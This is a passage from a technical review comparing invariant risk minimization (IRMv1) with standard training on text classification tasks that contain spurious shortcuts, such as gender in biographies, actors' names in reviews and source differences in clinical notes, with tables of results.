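| Confounding | Book reviews | 50.1 ± 0.6% | 63.8 ± 3.2% |
| Confounding | News | 24.4 ± 1.0% | 69.9 ± 1.4% |
| Confounding | Films | 62.2 ± 0.5% | 69.1 ± 1.2% |
| Selection | Book reviews | 54.4 ± 0.5% | 72.1 ± 0.4% |
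| Selection | News | 75.6 ± 0.8% | 83.6 ± 1.0% |
| Selection | Films | 20.9 ± 0.6% | 70.1 ± 2.5% |

IRMv1 wins all nine comparisons, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, and most of these margins are many times the spread. On new texts from the training environments it loses 2.2 to 11.7 points, because the shortcut still helps there. The frozen encoder probably contributes to these results. A linear layer with at most a few thousand weights can't memorize tens of thousands of labels, so the penalty can't vanish the way it does for large networks.

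The results have two weaknesses. Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ = 100 by accuracy in the reversed environment, a flaw the original Colored MNIST experiment shares. Their confounding results also conflict with the search they used to choose λ. In that search, which averages over several shortcut strengths, ERM beats IRMv1 under confounding for every task, noise level and value of λ. On book reviews with 20% label noise, for example, ERM scores 75.2% and IRMv1 at most 72.3%. They write that IRMv1 consistently wins the search, so their description, the reported scores or both are wrong. The results for the other two mechanisms don't conflict with the search.

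### Biographies and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues also used a naturally occurring shortcut, the correlation between gender and profession. They built ten tasks from *Bias in Bios*, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labeled by profession and gender. Each task paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one. They resampled the biographies to set the strength of the correlation. In training, 99% of people in one environment and 80% in the other had the typical gender for their profession, while nobody in the test data did. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels, because the vocabulary of a profession would otherwise predict it too well.

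With λ = 1,000, IRMv1 raised average test accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. It improved on ERM for all ten pairs, but the gain varied widely. It was 57.1 ± 1.3 points for professors and psychologists and 6.6 ± 13.2, indistinguishable from zero, for DJs and paralegals. The average gain was 43.9 points for professions with similar biographies and 26.9 for dissimilar ones, mainly because ERM already did better when the biographies clearly distinguished the professions.

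Gains were much smaller when the shortcut appeared in few texts and had a meaning of its own. The researchers put actors' names into 5% of film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman in positive ones and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The name matched the label every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. They then tested three versions of each review, one unchanged, one with the matching name and one with the misleading name.

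| Method | Accuracy over all three versions | Average drop caused by the misleading name |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9 ± 0.4% | 18.6 ± 0.2 points |
| IRMv1, λ = 10 | 74.5 ± 0.7% | 14.6 ± 0.2 points |
| IRMv1, λ = 100 | 70.4 ± 0.8% | 4.9 ± 0.2 points |

A strong penalty makes the names matter less but also lowers accuracy. The average drop of 4.9 points is misleading because it combines two effects that partly cancel. At λ = 100, Freeman's name in a negative review lowers accuracy by 14.8 points, while Sandler's name in a positive review raises it by 5.1 because the classifier has started to use his name in reverse, as a sign of a positive review.

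### When the sources have different shares of positive labels

Clinical datasets often combine notes from several sites, and the sites can differ in how common a condition is. A model that recognizes a site's writing style can then use it to predict the label. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with pairs of real text sources. In training, about 20% of the texts from one source and 80% from the other have a positive label. The out-of-distribution test reverses these shares.

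They tried 16 random settings for each method, chose the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy, and trained with that setting using five random seeds. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, where a group is a combination of source and label. Downsampling discards training texts until the label no longer correlates with the source.

| Task | ERM | IRM | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
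| Drug abuse in clinical notes | 83 ± 3% | 85 ± 2% | 87 ± 2% |
| Mortality from clinical notes | 37 ± 6% | 40 ± 5% | 47 ± 5% |
| Hate speech | 51 ± 5% | 51 ± 3% | 61 ± 5% |

IRM's margins over ERM are 2, 3 and 0 points, all within the spread. One reason is that IRM's condition doesn't suit this problem. The two sites have different shares of positive notes, so a phrase that is three times as common in positive notes as in negative ones at both sites still indicates a different chance of a positive label at each. Exact IRM would therefore exclude it. In the experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues, by contrast, the classes were equally common in both environments.

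Tan and colleagues instead derive a condition that requires predictions to match within each label, which the phrase would satisfy. CDANN matches features within each label, but it averaged 56% on the three tasks, compared with 57% for ERM and 59% for IRM, so choosing a more suitable condition was not enough. Downsampling averaged 65% and needs no more information than IRM, since both use the source of each training text.

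### What the gains depend on

In the text experiments where IRMv1 clearly beat ERM, the researchers knew the shortcut and built environments in which its strength differed. Natural divisions of the data have been less useful. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, IRM showed no consistent advantage on the WILDS benchmark, which covers natural shifts and includes language tasks. The need to know the shortcut makes IRMv1 less useful in practice, because someone who can label the shortcut can also try to remove it by balancing the training data. Grunenwald and colleagues didn't compare IRMv1 with balancing or other rival methods.

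IRMv1's test accuracy also tended to rise when Grunenwald and colleagues widened the gap between the two environments while keeping the shortcut's average strength fixed. A small gap was often enough for some gain, much as Choe and colleagues had found on Colored MNIST.

Whether IRMv1 beats ERM can depend on label noise. In the search over λ for the news task with a label-generated shortcut, ERM scored 80.7% with clean labels, ahead of IRMv1's 73.3% at λ = 100. With a quarter of the labels flipped, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRMv1 rose to 80.5%. Noise makes the text less predictive of the label, so ERM relies more on the inserted word. Even with clean labels, though, IRMv1 beat ERM by 26 points on book reviews and 17 points on films.

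Dranker and colleagues varied three other conditions. IRMv1 improved as more of the training examples contained the shortcut, probably because the penalty then had more evidence that the shortcut was unstable. IRMv1's advantage grew when the shortcut became a stronger clue, because ERM deteriorated faster. With less data, IRMv1 lost its advantage on the natural shortcuts, and for word overlap it beat ERM only at the largest training size. Some of its runs on the smaller datasets also collapsed to near-chance accuracy in both training and validation, which a user could detect without data from a new environment.
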